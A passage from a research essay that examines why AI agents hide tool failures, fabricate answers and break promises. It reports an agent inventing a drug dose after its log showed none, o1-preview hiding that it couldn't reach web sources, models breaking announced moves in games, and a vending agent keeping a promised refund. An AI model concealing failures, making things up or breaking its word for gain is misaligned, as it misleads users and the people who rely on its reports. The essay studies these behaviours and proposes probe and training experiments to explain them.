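The agents' logs come closer to showing knowledge. In one run, an agent looking for a patient's dose of Xarelto, a blood thinner, logged "Dose found: None" and then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. Guo and colleagues conclude that agents often know they lack the information. This agent did have evidence of the failure when it answered, but a model can overlook a line in a log, and the researchers suggest that agents may treat error messages as minor glitches. The run was also one of ten chosen as illustrations,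 so it doesn't show how often agents had such a clear warning.

Follow-up experiments on three models suggest that agents hid the problem because of pressure to produce an answer. Many of the tasks required a fixed format, such as a choice from a list. Without that requirement, the share of tasks in which agents hid the problem fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5 and from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi-K2. The format didn't affect what the agents knew about the file, so ignorance can't explain the change. Perhaps they were following the format too literally, since an agent told to reply only with A, B, C or D has no permitted way to report a broken tool.

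An explicit instruction to report problems and not guess also helped. It lowered DeepSeek's rate from 63.8% to 25% and Kimi's from 83.3% to 50%, but many failures remained, as with the facts about the runtime.

GPT-5's results are some evidence that training can help. OpenAI had trained the model against deception, and it never hid the fact that a document didn't exist. It often wrote a substitute but always labelled it as synthetic. However, when the document existed and GPT-5 had no tool to download it, it failed to mention this in 72.5% of tasks. The training had apparently not taught it to report failures in general.

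### Reasoning that states the limit

The reasoning that some models write out before they reply can provide more direct evidence of what they know. In 2024, researchers asked OpenAI's o1-preview for a brownie recipe with online references. According to The Verge's *OpenAI’s new model is better at reasoning and, occasionally, deceiving*, the model wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't access web addresses, but continued without telling the user. Halstead and Westover report that o3-mini's reasoning frequently reveals intentional deception when the model claims to have done something beyond its abilities. They suspect that this results from how OpenAI trained it to reason about safety rules, but also propose other explanations and experiments to distinguish between them.

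In the brownie case, the model wrote down the limit before it replied, so ignorance can't explain the reply. The case doesn't show why the model went ahead. It might have been trying to satisfy the request, or it might have produced references because such recipes usually have them. Both models are old, and written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determines the answer.

An admission after the fact is weaker evidence that an agent knew it couldn't keep its promise. When TechRadar's editor challenged ChatGPT about his missing spreadsheet, it correctly explained that it couldn't work in the background. But the editor had just made clear that he suspected as much, and a model that tends to agree with users would have confirmed this whether or not it could have stated the limit from the start.

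Models do sometimes admit to things they haven't done. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method, tried on a version of GPT-5, for training models to report when they break instructions or take shortcuts. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that in tests for invented facts, the model made something up and admitted it 39.2% of the time, and made something up without admitting it 2.9% of the time. But 11% of the time it confessed to making something up when it hadn't, so more than a fifth of its confessions were false. To learn anything from ChatGPT's admission, one would have to challenge it equally firmly about a limit it doesn't have and see whether it agreed to that too.

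### Promises broken for gain

Other evidence concerns agents that broke promises because they gained by it. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put nine models into six simple games. In one, three fishers share a lake and each can catch up to five fish, but if the total exceeds nine, everyone gets nothing. The prompt gives the model a move it has "publicly announced" and the moves the others have announced, along with an instruction to maximize its own payout and a request for its actual move. On average, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of situations, with rates ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

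Some of these departures were harmless. If an agent has announced a catch of two fish and the others have announced four each, the lake will collapse, so the agent helps everybody by catching one instead. The models took such opportunities 72.9% of the time, compared with 38.4% for opportunities to gain at the group's expense. The researchers also wrote the announcements, so no model broke a promise it had chosen to make.

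Shi and colleagues then had GPT-5.1 rate each of the 20,428 departures for signs that the model was aware of breaking its word. It found no acknowledgement in 54% of them. Unacknowledged departures were a majority for only four of the nine models, although the paper says that most models broke their word without expressing any awareness. Qwen3-235B acknowledged nearly four in five of its departures. The ratings rely on the short explanation each model gave with its move, which can omit something the model took into account. In one of the published examples, an agent recorded as catching five fish explained why it would keep its promise to catch none. This may be because the recorded move was the most common of five attempts and the explanation came from a different attempt.

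Andon Labs recorded a more deliberate case in a simulated vending business run by Claude Opus 4.6. The system prompt told the model to do "whatever it takes" to maximize its bank balance after a year. According to the website Claude World, a customer named Bonnie complained about an expired Snickers bar, and the agent promised her a $3.50 refund but never sent it. Its reasoning included the words "Every dollar counts". The newsletter AIport reports that the agent debated whether to pay only after it had promised the refund.

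The agent clearly had the promise in mind when it kept the money. But it could have paid, so the case offers no evidence about whether an agent without a scheduler knows that it can't send a reminder. None of the three explanations fits the case well either. The agent was pursuing the goal its deployer had set, and the obvious remedy is a better goal.

The simulation may also have affected its behavior. In a later post, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs notes that a model can rationalize such conduct if it thinks no real people are affected. Opus 4.8 declined to fix prices with a competitor, reasoning that doing so was risky and probably against the rules, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed a minimum price to its competitors and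 soon sold below it.

### Results that would decide between the explanations

Shi and colleagues suggest looking inside the models, since written reasoning can leave things out. One method is to train a probe, a small classifier that detects a particular piece of information in a model's internal activity. Anthropic already examines internal activity for signs that a model thinks it is being tested. To study empty promises, researchers could ask a model whether it will run again after its reply, in deployments with and without a scheduler, and train a probe on the cases it answers correctly. They could then apply the probe when the model writes "I'll remind you at 9 am."

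If the probe found no sign of the limit when the model made the promise, ignorance would be the likely cause, even if the model can state the limit when asked. If it found signs of the limit in most empty promises, information alone would probably not be enough to prevent them. Because a probe can detect information that has no effect on the reply, researchers would still have to check that the model uses it, for example by strengthening the signal and seeing whether the promise disappears.

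A probe couldn't show whether such promises come from imitation or from training to please, because the model could represent the limit internally in either case. Telling the two apart would take a training experiment with three copies of one model. One copy would be trained on follow-up requests with a grader that sees only its replies, and another with a grader that also sees its tools and tool calls. The third would get no rewards and would instead be trained on conversations in which a software assistant describes its own situation correctly.

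If only the copy whose grader was shown the tool calls stopped making empty promises, the reward would be the likely cause of those promises. If the third copy improved as much, the main cause would be a lack of good examples to imitate. The test would have to include deployments with a working scheduler, because otherwise a copy that had learned to always say "I can't" would look as honest as one that had learned to tell when it could keep a promise.
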